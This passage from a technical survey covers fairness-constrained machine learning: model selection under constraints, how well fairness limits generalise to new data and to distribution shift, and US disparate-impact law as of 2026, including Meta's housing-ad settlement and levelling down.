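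*Where to Intervene?* (2026) provides narrower evidence, testing the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues on synthetic data generated with privacy protection. The full algorithm modestly improved fairness and largely preserved accuracy. The grid search, which had worked well in the original experiments, did not give reliable improvements. The paper describes the gains from constrained training as consistent in one place and inconsistent in another, so it is weak support for either view.

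*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) uses an augmented Lagrangian to train classifiers on inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. The method limits the squared difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities, so a limit of 0.01 allows a difference of ten percentage points. All 30 constrained runs met their limit at least once during training, so each had a model to select. Meeting a limit on average probabilities at one point in training is a much weaker result than meeting a limit on decisions with new data.

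Results also vary widely for thresholds set after training. In Narla's tests, demographic-parity thresholds reduced the gap between groups by 96% to 97% for all three models on one set of law-school records. On health-care data, they reduced it by 81% for logistic regression and 86% for gradient boosting, but they nearly tripled it for a random forest, from 0.089 to 0.253. On COMPAS, where groups with fewer than 30 test records determined the result, the gap grew for two of the three models.

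Stochastic training also adds variation, because the random choice of batches changes the final parameters. Roy and Mohapatra (2026), in *Fairness Uncertainty Quantification*, construct confidence intervals for the unfairness on test data that results from this randomness. A researcher could use such an interval to judge whether a difference of a point or two between methods is larger than the difference between two runs of the same method.

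### Choosing settings when error and violation conflict

In ordinary training, an engineer picks the learning rate with the lowest validation error. With constraints, the engineer has to consider both error and constraint violation, and the setting with the lowest error often has the largest violation. Researchers sometimes avoid choosing a setting by plotting every trade-off on the test data. Cotter and colleagues object that a practitioner has to choose one model in advance, using only training and validation data.

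They tried several rules, found none perfect and settled on one based on ranks. It ranks the settings by validation loss and again by their largest validation violation, then picks the setting whose worse rank is closest to the top. Ties go to the setting with the lower loss. The rule never picks a setting that another one beats on both loss and violation. The same rule, applied to the training data, picks the best single model from a run. The table shows an invented example.

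| Setting | Validation error | Violation (points) | Error rank | Violation rank | Worse rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.0% | 6.0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 14.2% | 3.0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 14.3% | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 14.6% | −0.2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 25.0% | −5.0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The rule picks C, although C breaks the limit and D meets it with 0.3 points more error. The choice also depends on which other settings the engineer tried. If the engineer added two more settings like E, with even higher errors and lower violations, C would drop to fifth place for violation and D to fourth, and the rule would pick D. The rule is better suited to comparing algorithms, where the aim is a reasonable balance, than to cases where the limit must be met.

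For a binding limit, the natural rule is to choose the settings with the lowest error among those that meet it on validation data. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (2020) automates this search by using earlier results to decide which settings to try next. With a maximum parity gap of 0.05, it found more accurate models that met the limit in fewer attempts than a search that ignored the limit. The method adds no constraint to training, and changing ordinary settings was often enough to meet the limit. For a linear model, the strength of regularisation had the most influence on fairness.

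Some settings act much like a penalty weight. In the Oklahoma experiment, the step size that the switching method uses to reduce violations largely determined the trade-off:

| Step size for the constraint | Loss | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.626 | 0.000 |
| 0.045 | 0.589 | 0.001 |
| 0.04 | 0.567 | 0.003 |
| 0.025 | 0.469 | 0.018 |

Kliachkin and colleagues chose 0.04 as a compromise between loss and violation. Meeting the limit would have required 0.05, at which the network learned little. The result of comparing algorithms can therefore depend on how the researchers weighed loss against violation, as well as on the algorithms.

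For penalties, the corresponding rule is to use the smallest weight that meets the limit. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) picks this weight by cross-validation for one baseline and uses a very large weight for another, stricter baseline. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) finds the weight by repeatedly halving an interval. At each midpoint it trains a model and runs statistical tests on held-out data to check whether the constraints hold. The search moves to larger weights if a test rejects any constraint and to smaller ones otherwise.

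This search assumes the constraint holds unless a test finds a violation, which is risky for small groups. Suppose a group's true recall is 60%, five points below its limit, and the held-out data contains 42 positive cases from that group, as many as the Adult validation set has for Black people. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the shortfall only about 16% of the time, so the search would usually move on to a smaller weight and make the shortfall worse.

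Picking the best of many settings creates a further bias, because some settings meet the limit on the validation data by luck. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) therefore picks a few promising settings on validation data and then tests them on calibration data not used in the search. One application aims to make true positive rates similar across groups while guaranteeing, with high probability, that the overall error stays below a chosen level.

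## Whether a limit met in training holds on new data

A model can meet a limit on its training data and miss it on new cases, as most of the mixtures in the 2018 comparison did. One reason is chance. A rate measured on a sample differs from the true rate in the population, and the standard error gives the typical size of the difference. For a true rate $p$ and a sample of $n$ cases, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

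If the true recall is 90% and there are 179 positive cases, the number for Black people in the Adult test data, the standard error of the measured recall is about 2.2 percentage points. A slack of two points is therefore within the sampling error. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 3,600 positive cases. The difference in recall between two groups includes the sampling error of both, so with 179 positives in each, its standard error is 3.2 points.

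This formula applies only to a model that was fixed before anyone looked at the sample. Training selects a model partly because it meets the limit on that sample. Suppose the limit is a recall of 90% and ten candidate models all have a true recall of 88%. Each has about an 18% chance of reaching 90% on a sample of 179 positives. If their errors are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least one will reach it, even though its true recall is below the limit. Training a neural network searches through far more than ten candidates, so it can overfit a limit just as it can overfit the labels.

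Thresholds set after training have the same problem on a smaller scale. In Narla's evaluations, group thresholds reduced the parity gap in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and task where it had been above 0.2. In each of the other five, they also reduced the gap when Narla either chose the thresholds on held-out data or left out very small groups. Where the original gap was below 0.05, thresholds widened it in three of four combinations, perhaps because the sampling error was as large as the gap.

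### Separate data for the two players

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, change the training game to reduce this overfitting. They published the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. Cotter and colleagues choose the multipliers on validation data, as engineers do with settings such as the learning rate. The model player works on the training set and the multiplier player checks the limits on a separate validation set:

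$$\hat{\mathcal L}_\theta=\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{training}}\big[\lambda_1\ell_0+\lambda_2\tilde\ell_1+\dots+\lambda_{m+1}\tilde\ell_m\big],\qquad \hat{\mathcal L}_\lambda=\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{validation}}\big[\lambda_2\ell_1+\dots+\lambda_{m+1}\ell_m\big].$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the loss on one case, $\ell_i$ is that case's contribution to the violation of limit $i$, and $\tilde\ell_i$ is the proxy for $\ell_i$. This is the earlier proxy-Lagrangian game, except that the players now use different data as well as different functions. Woodworth and colleagues proposed correcting a classifier on fresh data for equalised odds, and this method extends their idea to limits in general.

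The validation data can influence the model only through the weights $\lambda$, and there are only $m+1$ of those, however many parameters the model has. The first algorithm in the paper makes this precise by rounding the weights to the nearest point on a fixed grid. For each grid point, an ideal optimiser returns one model, using only the training data. The training data therefore determines a finite list of $N$ possible models, and the validation data merely selects among them. A standard inequality bounds the error of all their measured violations at once, and a fine enough grid has $\ln N=m\ln(10\tilde B/\epsilon)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every true violation is then within

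$$B\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(10\tilde B/\epsilon)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the violation measured on $n$ validation cases. $B$ is the range of one case's contribution to a limit, $\tilde B$ is the largest size of any loss or proxy, and $\epsilon$ is the accuracy of the optimisation. The number of limits $m$ appears in this bound and the size of the model does not. When both players use the same data, the corresponding bound grows with the complexity of the model class.

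With $B=1$, $\tilde B=10$, $\epsilon=0.01$, $\delta=5\%$ and 10,000 validation cases, the bound is 2.5 percentage points for one limit and 7.0 points for ten. The bound is larger for limits on small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the data, each member contributes ten times as much to the group's rate as to the overall rate, which makes the bound ten times as large.

The size of the model still affects both the bound on the loss and the proof that the game brings the validation violations close to zero. The first algorithm assumes an ideal optimiser, and the second uses gradient descent instead but requires strongly convex losses, so neither theorem covers neural networks.

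Cotter and colleagues therefore tested simplified versions of the method that have no guarantee. The first test used simulated data designed to cause overfitting, with 1,000 points drawn from two overlapping normal distributions and 1,000 features. The models had to reach a recall of 97%. Enforcing this limit on separate data consistently brought the models closer to it on test data, but slightly reduced accuracy. The improvement was largest for a network with 100 hidden units and smallest for a linear model.

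The table shows test results on four real data sets, averaged over 100 random splits. Each cell gives the error rate, then the largest violation in percentage points. In runs that gave the players one data set, both used all the training data, while in runs with two, each used half.

| Data set and model | No constraints | One data set | Two data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, linear | 14.2% / 30.0 | 17.3% / 2.2 | 19.9% / −0.8 |
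| Business Entity Resolution, look-up tables | 15.6% / 27.8 | 22.2% / 7.3 | 22.1% / 7.2 |
| Adult, neural network | 15.6% / 7.5 | 15.6% / 1.1 | 16.9% / 0.5 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 35.3% / 4.6 | 35.3% / 3.8 | 37.8% / 0.4 |

Separate data reduced the violation on three of the four data sets and raised the error on the same three. On COMPAS, the model trained on half the data had a lower training error (15.4% against 21.6%) but a higher test error, so it had overfitted more. Cotter and colleagues deliberately chose networks that were too complex for Adult and COMPAS, which makes the benefit look larger than it would be for a model of sensible size. The remaining violations are averages across runs, so some runs must have exceeded a limit by more.

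On Business Entity Resolution, the difference between the training and test violations fell from 4.7 to 3.2 points. But the game also left a larger violation on the validation data, so the test violation hardly changed.

### Fairness overfitting

In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025), Laakom, Chen and colleagues measured how much the gap between two groups grows from training data to test data. They used the COMPAS and Adult datasets and grouped people by gender or race. Besides ordinary training, they tested three methods for demographic parity and two for equalised odds or equal opportunity. All five add a fairness penalty to the loss, so the study does not cover limits enforced through multipliers. Each result averages 1,050 training runs.

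On COMPAS, every method compared had a larger gap on test data than on training data, especially with few training cases. Some penalties slightly reduced this overfitting, but others made it worse, sometimes doubling it compared with ordinary training. The table shows the gap between men and women on the COMPAS test data, in percentage points. DiffDP penalises the gap in average predictions, while HSIC and Prejudice Remover penalise two measures of statistical dependence between predictions and group.

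| Method | 250 training cases | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover | 12.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

A training gap cannot be negative, so DiffDP's average overfitting was at most 5.6 points with 250 cases and at most 2.6 points with 2,500. The other two gaps barely changed with more data, which suggests that they were already mostly present in training and the penalty was too weak to remove them.

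Part of the measured overfitting is sampling noise. Laakom and colleagues compare the training gap with the average gap on fresh samples of the same size. Even if a model's true positive rate is 50% in both groups, the rates measured on 500 new people from each group will differ by 2.5 points on average, so a model with no true gap can appear to overfit.

Laakom and colleagues also derive bounds on the overfitting. The simplest one, for demographic parity and $n$ training cases, is

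$$\sqrt{\frac n2\;\mathbb E\!\left[\Big(\frac1{n_A+2}+\frac1{n_B+2}\Big)^2\right] I(W;V)} ,$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the group sizes. $I(W;V)$ is the mutual information between the trained model $W$ and the features and groups $V$ in the training data, which measures how much the model reveals about its sample. For two equal groups the bound is close to $\sqrt{8I/n}$. With a 90/10 split it is 2.8 times as large for the same information. For equalised odds, the bound depends on the smallest of the four combinations of group and label.

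A large network can hold so much information about its training sample that this bound becomes useless. The tighter versions use a coin flip to choose which case in each pair goes into training, then measure how well the difference in fairness loss indicates the results of the flips. These bounds followed the measured overfitting closely, but estimating them takes many training runs. They describe a training method's average behavior and cannot certify a particular model.

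Because imbalance increases the bound, Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. The improvement, shown in the last column of the table, ranged from large to almost none. The 0.3-point figure for DiffDP probably refers to averages of scores that vary little from person to person. For yes-or-no decisions at rates near 50%, noise alone would produce a gap of about 1.6 points if the test samples also had 2,500 cases.

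Two papers from 2026 extend this theory. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) gives bounds for a randomised majority vote and for its deterministic counterpart, which matters because many guarantees for constrained training cover only randomised classifiers. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, study engineers who look at the same data repeatedly, for example to choose a checkpoint or decide when to stop. They show that the information revealed at each look adds up. For a single positive rate, their inequality bounds the average difference between the sample and the population by

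$$\sqrt{\frac{I+\ln 2}{2n}} .$$

With 10,000 cases and one nat of information (about 1.4 bits) per look, the bound is 0.9 percentage points after one look and 3.2 points after twenty. Zamani and colleagues also point out that a model's parity gap on new data can differ from the gap measured in training, even if the model reveals little about who belonged to which group in training. Keeping the gap close to its measured value requires limiting what the model reveals about groups and features together.

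### When new cases come from a different distribution

All these results assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. If the mix of cases changes, a model can violate a limit even though its behaviour on each kind of case stays the same. Suppose a bank can review at most 5% of payments, and its filter flags 2% of domestic payments and 12% of foreign ones. When 80% of payments are domestic, the filter flags 4% of the total. If the domestic share falls to 50% in the holiday season, it flags 7%. More training data from the rest of the year would not prevent this. A separate 5% cap for each kind of payment would hold under any mix, provided the rates within each kind stayed the same.

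Limits on recall and the false positive rate still hold if fraud only becomes more common, because each rate is measured within one class. They can fail if fraudulent or legitimate payments start to look different.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) considers a case where the distributions of both classes have changed. An engineer has plenty of labelled data from an old setting, the source, and a little from the new one, the target. A classifier that keeps its type I error below $\alpha$ on the source may exceed $\alpha$ on the target, and there may be too few target cases to detect this. Earlier theory covered only shifts in the class whose error rate is not limited.

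Their procedure first uses the target sample to find all classifiers that appear to meet the limit and have a type II error close to the best. It then raises the permitted type I error on the source, starting from $\alpha$, until at least one of these classifiers passes, and drops the rest. Suppose the limit is 5% and two classifiers each wrongly flag 3 of 60 target negatives. On 10,000 source negatives, one has a type I error of 7% and the other 11%. Ignoring the procedure's small tolerances, the source level rises to 7% and only the first classifier remains. In the second stage, the procedure uses the positives from both settings to choose among the remaining classifiers. If the two settings disagree, it uses only the target positives.

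If the source data is informative, the procedure improves both errors; otherwise, it does about as well as using the target data alone, because it considers only classifiers that have already passed the target test. The guarantee applies to surrogate errors and allows the type I error to exceed $\alpha$ by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of target negatives. It requires labelled target cases from both classes, so a team with only unlabelled new data cannot use it.

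### Margins, held-out tests, new thresholds and monitoring

The four common remedies differ in what they guarantee.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limit in training | None, unless the margin covers every model that training could choose | New cases follow the training distribution |
| Held-out test | A chance of at most $\delta$ of releasing a model that breaks the limit | New cases follow the test distribution, and the test data played no part in training |
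| New threshold from recent unlabelled cases | The positive rate, up to sampling error | The next cases resemble the recent ones |
| Monitoring | None in advance | Outcomes arrive soon enough to act on |

The easiest safeguard is to train to a tighter limit. An engineer who needs a recall of 90% can train for 93%. But the right margin depends on how much the model overfits, which the training data does not show. Rigollet and Tong's margin covers every model in their class, but in the earlier example it required about 77,000 negative cases.

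A held-out test needs far fewer cases because it checks only one finished model. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) builds such a test into the training algorithm. The algorithm splits the data in two, uses the first part to choose a candidate model that is predicted to pass, and tests the candidate on the second part. If the test doesn't give enough confidence that the candidate meets every limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

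For a required recall of 90% and 179 held-out positives, an exact test with $\delta=5\%$ passes only models that catch at least 168 of them, or 93.9%. A model with a true recall of exactly 90% passes 4.9% of the time, but a good model with a true recall of 95% still fails about 19% of the time. Thomas and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any bounded quantity but is stricter here, requiring 178 of the 179. They also use Student's t-test, which needs less data but is only approximately valid.

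"Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines" tested its algorithms on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting from nine entrance exams whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0. Over 250 trials, they were the only algorithms tested that reliably enforced all five definitions of fairness at $\delta=5\%$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of returning a model that violates the chosen definition. They had no significant loss of accuracy once they had enough data to return a model. The reduction of Agarwal and colleagues and the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues each violated at least one definition.

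The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure releases a bad model. It does not mean 95% of released models are good. If every candidate has a true recall just under 90%, the test rejects about 95% of them, and every model it releases breaks the limit. The guarantee also fails if a team keeps submitting new candidates to the same test data. After ten independent attempts with bad models, the chance that one passes can reach 40%. Testing each of the ten at $\delta=0.5\%$ keeps the total chance below 5%. The rank method for Neyman-Pearson thresholds relies on the same assumptions but chooses a threshold instead of rejecting a model.

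None of this protects against a later shift in the data. To meet a 5% cap on the positive rate after a shift, the bank in the example can reset the threshold to the 500th-highest score among its latest 10,000 payments. This needs no labels. The standard error of the new rate is about 0.2 percentage points, so the bank could aim slightly below 5% to allow for it.

Unlabelled data cannot restore a limit on recall, precision or false positives in the same way, and resetting the threshold can do harm. Suppose a fraud filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, and fraud rises from 1% to 5% of payments. The share of payments flagged rises from 1.8% to about 5% because there is more fraud to catch. Resetting the threshold to flag 1.8% again would let through at least 64% of the fraud.

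Monitoring at least reveals that a limit has failed. Narla applies a method called CUSUM, which adds up small excesses over time, to the gap between groups after deployment. For a positive rate $r_t$ on day $t$ and a cap $\kappa$, the running total is

$$C_t=\max\big(0,\ C_{t-1}+r_t-\kappa-k\big),$$

where $k$ is a small allowance for noise, and the alarm goes off when $C_t$ exceeds a chosen level. With a cap of 5%, an allowance of half a point and an alarm level of four points, the bank's total stays at zero while the filter flags 4% of payments. Once it flags 7%, the total grows by 1.5 points a day and triggers the alarm on the third day. A lower alarm level would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. Narla tested the method only on a simulated shift.

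Limits on rates that depend on true labels, such as recall, are harder to monitor. A lender may wait months to learn who defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It can estimate recall only if it approves some applicants it would otherwise reject, for example a small random sample of them.

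## Whether the constraint matches the real-world rule

A model can keep to its limit on new data and still break the rule behind it, because someone has to turn the rule into a formula and can get it wrong. One of the papers that introduced proxy constraints contains such a mistake. In their 2018 preprint on two-player games, Cotter and colleagues use an "80% rule" to explain why training should aim at true counts. In the notation used here, with $D_{\min}$ for the members of a minority, their constraint is

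$$\frac1{|D|}\sum_{x\in D_{\min}} I[f(x;\theta)>0]\ \ge\ \frac{0.8}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} I[f(x;\theta)>0].$$

Both sides of the constraint have the same denominator, so at least 80% of all positive predictions must go to the minority. The preprint also describes the constraint this way in words, so the formula is not a misprint. But the 80% rule in US employment law compares selection rates. Goh and colleagues had stated the rule that way two years earlier, requiring decisions to favour one group at least 80% as often as the other.

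Suppose 200 minority and 800 majority applicants apply for a job. The table shows three ways to select among them.

| Minority selected | Majority selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | Minority share of those selected | Employment rule | Preprint's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 100% | 20% | Passes | Fails |
| 40 (20%) | 10 (1.25%) | 6% | 80% | Fails | Passes |
| 31 (15.5%) | 160 (20%) | 78% | 16% | Fails | Fails |

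Suppose an employer has 200 minority applicants and 800 majority applicants. Selecting 20% of each group treats the groups identically, but it fails the preprint's formula. The employer would select 40 minority applicants and 160 majority applicants, while the formula would allow at most 10 from the majority. Even if the employer selected all 200 minority applicants, it could select only 50 from the majority.

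If the minority makes up a share $q$ of applicants, the formula requires its selection rate to be at least $4(1-q)/q$ times the majority's, which is 16 times when $q = 0.2$. The employment rule also protects the majority, so the minority's rate can be at most 1.25 times the majority's. A classifier can satisfy both only if $q$ is at least about 0.76, which would mean the group is not a minority of the applicants.

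A subtler mistake would be to divide the left-hand side by the size of the minority instead of the whole set, which would require the minority's rate to be at least 80% of the overall rate. The third row passes that version, because 80% of the overall rate of 19.1% is 15.3%. It fails the employment rule, which compares the groups with each other.

The preprint traces its rule to the *Housing for Older Persons Act of 1995*, but the Act's rule is different. US law generally forbids landlords to turn away families with children. The Act lets housing intended for people aged 55 or over exclude these families if, among other conditions, at least 80% of the occupied units have a resident of that age. Like the preprint's formula, this is a share of a total, but it counts occupied homes rather than decisions about applicants.

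The mistake doesn't affect the preprint's theorems or its census experiment, which limited each group's recall. The argument for using true counts is also still valid, provided the engineer counts the right quantity.

### What the employment rule measures

The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other US agencies adopted in 1978. An employer calculates a selection rate for each race, sex or ethnic group by dividing the number of people selected from the group by the number of applicants from it. If a group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact.

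Under the Guidelines, a ratio above 80% can still count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 80% may not count if it rests on small numbers. Suppose an employer hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. The ratio is 70%, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 80%. If another employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 84%, which is above the threshold even though the difference in hiring rates is more than eleven times its standard error.

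The ratio is also lenient when an employer accepts most applicants. An employer that accepts 99% of men and 80% of women passes with a ratio of 81%, even though it rejects women twenty times as often as men.

The rates count only people who applied, so an employer that discourages women from applying may improve its ratio, and a constraint computed on the applicant file cannot detect that conduct. Under the Guidelines, discouraging applicants can be a reason to find adverse impact even when the difference in rates is small.

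### Disparate-impact law in 2026

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that applies the same rule to everyone can be unlawful because of its effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, to include this doctrine. The employer had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, although neither was significantly related to doing the job.

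A claim that reaches trial has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

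A rate constraint is relevant mainly to the first step. A classifier that fails the four-fifths comparison may still be lawful if it predicts job performance well enough, and passing does not guarantee that a classifier is lawful. Constrained training could matter more at the third step. If it produces an equally accurate model with a smaller gap in selection rates, a worker could point to that model as the alternative.

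*Executive Order 14281* (2025) told the EEOC to drop disparate-impact claims from its enforcement, including by dismissing lawsuits, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The law firm says this makes it difficult to act against hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally. In December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule removing disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money.

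On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It reasoned mainly that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. In its view, a disparity should lead to liability only when it strongly suggests intentional discrimination, and courts should presume that selection procedures are related to the job. The Justice Department said that, in practice, employers may use aptitude tests, criminal background checks and SAT scores despite unequal outcomes.

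In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) then proposed to end the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and other organisations give the make-up of their workforce or membership by race and sex. On 31 July the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the Guidelines from federal personnel rules, though Ntlakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026), expects limited practical effect on private employers.

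The EEOC also plans to rescind its own interpretive parts of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. According to the EEOC's summary, the change would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

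None of this repeals Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact. Workers can still sue, and as the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) puts it, liability will not disappear with the Guidelines. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applications, a federal court in California let a disparate-impact claim under Title VII go forward in July 2024. In May 2025, it allowed a disparate-impact claim under the federal age discrimination law to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

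Some local rules also use the four-fifths ratio. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an audit showing each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply with a ratio of 50%. A 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found weak enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

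### Using group membership to meet a limit

An employer can break the law by the way it corrects a disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had given its firefighters promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. Both of the lower rates are far below four-fifths of the white rate. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and white and Hispanic firefighters sued. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of race was unlawful. The city needed a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would have lost a disparate-impact lawsuit, and failing the four-fifths comparison was not enough to provide one.

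Title VII also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In much of US hiring, this rules out the group thresholds described earlier, even where they would be the most accurate way to meet a limit.

Training with a constraint needs group labels only in the training data, so the finished model can apply one formula and one threshold to everyone. But if the model receives the group as an input, training may recreate a separate threshold for each group, as happened with the logistic classifier of Chamon and colleagues.

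Lawyers disagree about whether this difference is enough. The majority in *Ricci* said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that taking race into account while building a model is not always discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view and treats even a neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, a parity constraint would be suspect no matter how the finished model makes its decisions.

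According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, a group of former agency leaders objects that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and ignores how the majority reconciled the two parts of the statute. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* (2026) notes that the opinion does not bind private employers.

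The risk has still grown. On 30 June 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers could previously defend group-conscious measures by showing that they had relied on those guidelines in good faith, but Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) says this defence is gone.

Some researchers look for methods that do not use a person's group at decision time. Deng, Diana and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Filtering via Disclosure-Controlled Proxies*, ask how a college could select a racially diverse class where the law forbids race-conscious admissions. They train a proxy on a small labelled sample and use its output to set each applicant's chance of selection. The proxy must reveal little more about any individual's group than each group's share of the population already does. This protects privacy, but the method could still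 fail a legal test based on purpose, because it aims for a balanced class.

### Meta's housing advertisements

The best-documented large-scale use of a constraint of this kind followed a lawsuit. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its targeting and delivery of housing ads broke the Fair Housing Act. Advertisers choose an eligible audience, but Meta's algorithms decide which of those people see the ad. The government alleged that these algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. Meta settled the same day without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing ads, and to build a system that would reduce disparities in who saw them.

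Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares the make-up of that audience with that of the eligible audience. If the two differ, it changes how the ad competes in later auctions. Meta knows the sex that users state in their profiles, but not their race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes. It adds noise to the totals to protect privacy.

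For sex, the variance is the difference between women's share of the eligible audience and their share of the impressions (the times the ad appeared on a screen). If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and receive 38% of the impressions, the variance is 12 percentage points. For race, the variance is the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the distribution of impressions to match that of the eligible audience.

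In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets. By the end of that year, the variance had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of covered housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. The consulting firm Guidehouse reviewed Meta's compliance and reported that it was meeting the targets.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues tested Meta's system from outside by buying ads. They confirmed that it reduced variance, but they argue that Meta could meet the settlement's terms without giving people much better access to housing.

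One of their objections is that the metric counts impressions instead of people. Suppose an ad for an audience of half men and half women appears once to each of 1,000 men and ten times to each of 100 women. The variance is zero, although ten times as many men as women have seen the ad.

The targets also count every ad equally, however many impressions it gets. If 81 small ads with 1,000 impressions each are within the bound and 19 large ones with 100,000 each are not, Meta meets the target for race, even though about 96% of the impressions come from ads that exceed the bound. Imana and colleagues point out that the terms would allow Meta to apply the system only to small advertisers.

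They also found that the system raised the advertiser's cost per person reached, so the same budget bought a smaller audience. An alternative they tested reached more people in every group at a lower cost, which suggests that the constraint does not require the extra cost.

The choice of baseline also limits the settlement. Variance compares the people who saw an ad with the audience the advertiser chose. If an advertiser picks an area where 90% of users are white, delivering 90% of the impressions to white users gives a variance of zero. Separate terms of the settlement restricted the targeting options open to housing advertisers.

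The settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended that period, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system or meet the targets. A similar federal case now looks unlikely, since the original complaint relied partly on disparate impact. Federal policy has also moved against the remedy. In 2022 the Justice Department accepted a system that adjusts ad delivery by estimated race, but in a 2026 opinion on employment it treated deliberate balancing by race as discrimination.

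### Levelling down

An ad system that narrows a gap by showing housing ads to fewer people is levelling down. A limit on the difference between two rates allows this, because lowering the higher rate satisfies it just as well as raising the lower one. Suppose a screening model detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Lowering the first figure to 70% makes recall equal, but the model then misses 20 more cancers for every 100 patients with cancer in the first group, without helping anyone in the second.

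*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that this is a common result of current practice. Many methods minimise the gap while keeping as much overall accuracy as possible, and making the better-served group worse off often closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. In the earlier lending example, levelling up (raising the lower rate instead) would have caused only four more errors than levelling down, but an algorithm that minimises errors would still level down. Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to measuring fairness only as equality between groups, without considering how well off anyone is. They propose minimum rate constraints instead, such as a recall of at least 85% in every group, which a model cannot meet by doing worse for one group.

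Minimum rates also have drawbacks. When a hospital has a fixed number of scans, raising one group's rate means lowering another's. If a model separates healthy from ill patients poorly in one group, it can reach 85% recall there only by raising more false alarms, so some healthy people will have unnecessary biopsies. In that case, it may be better to collect more data on that group or find a more informative test.

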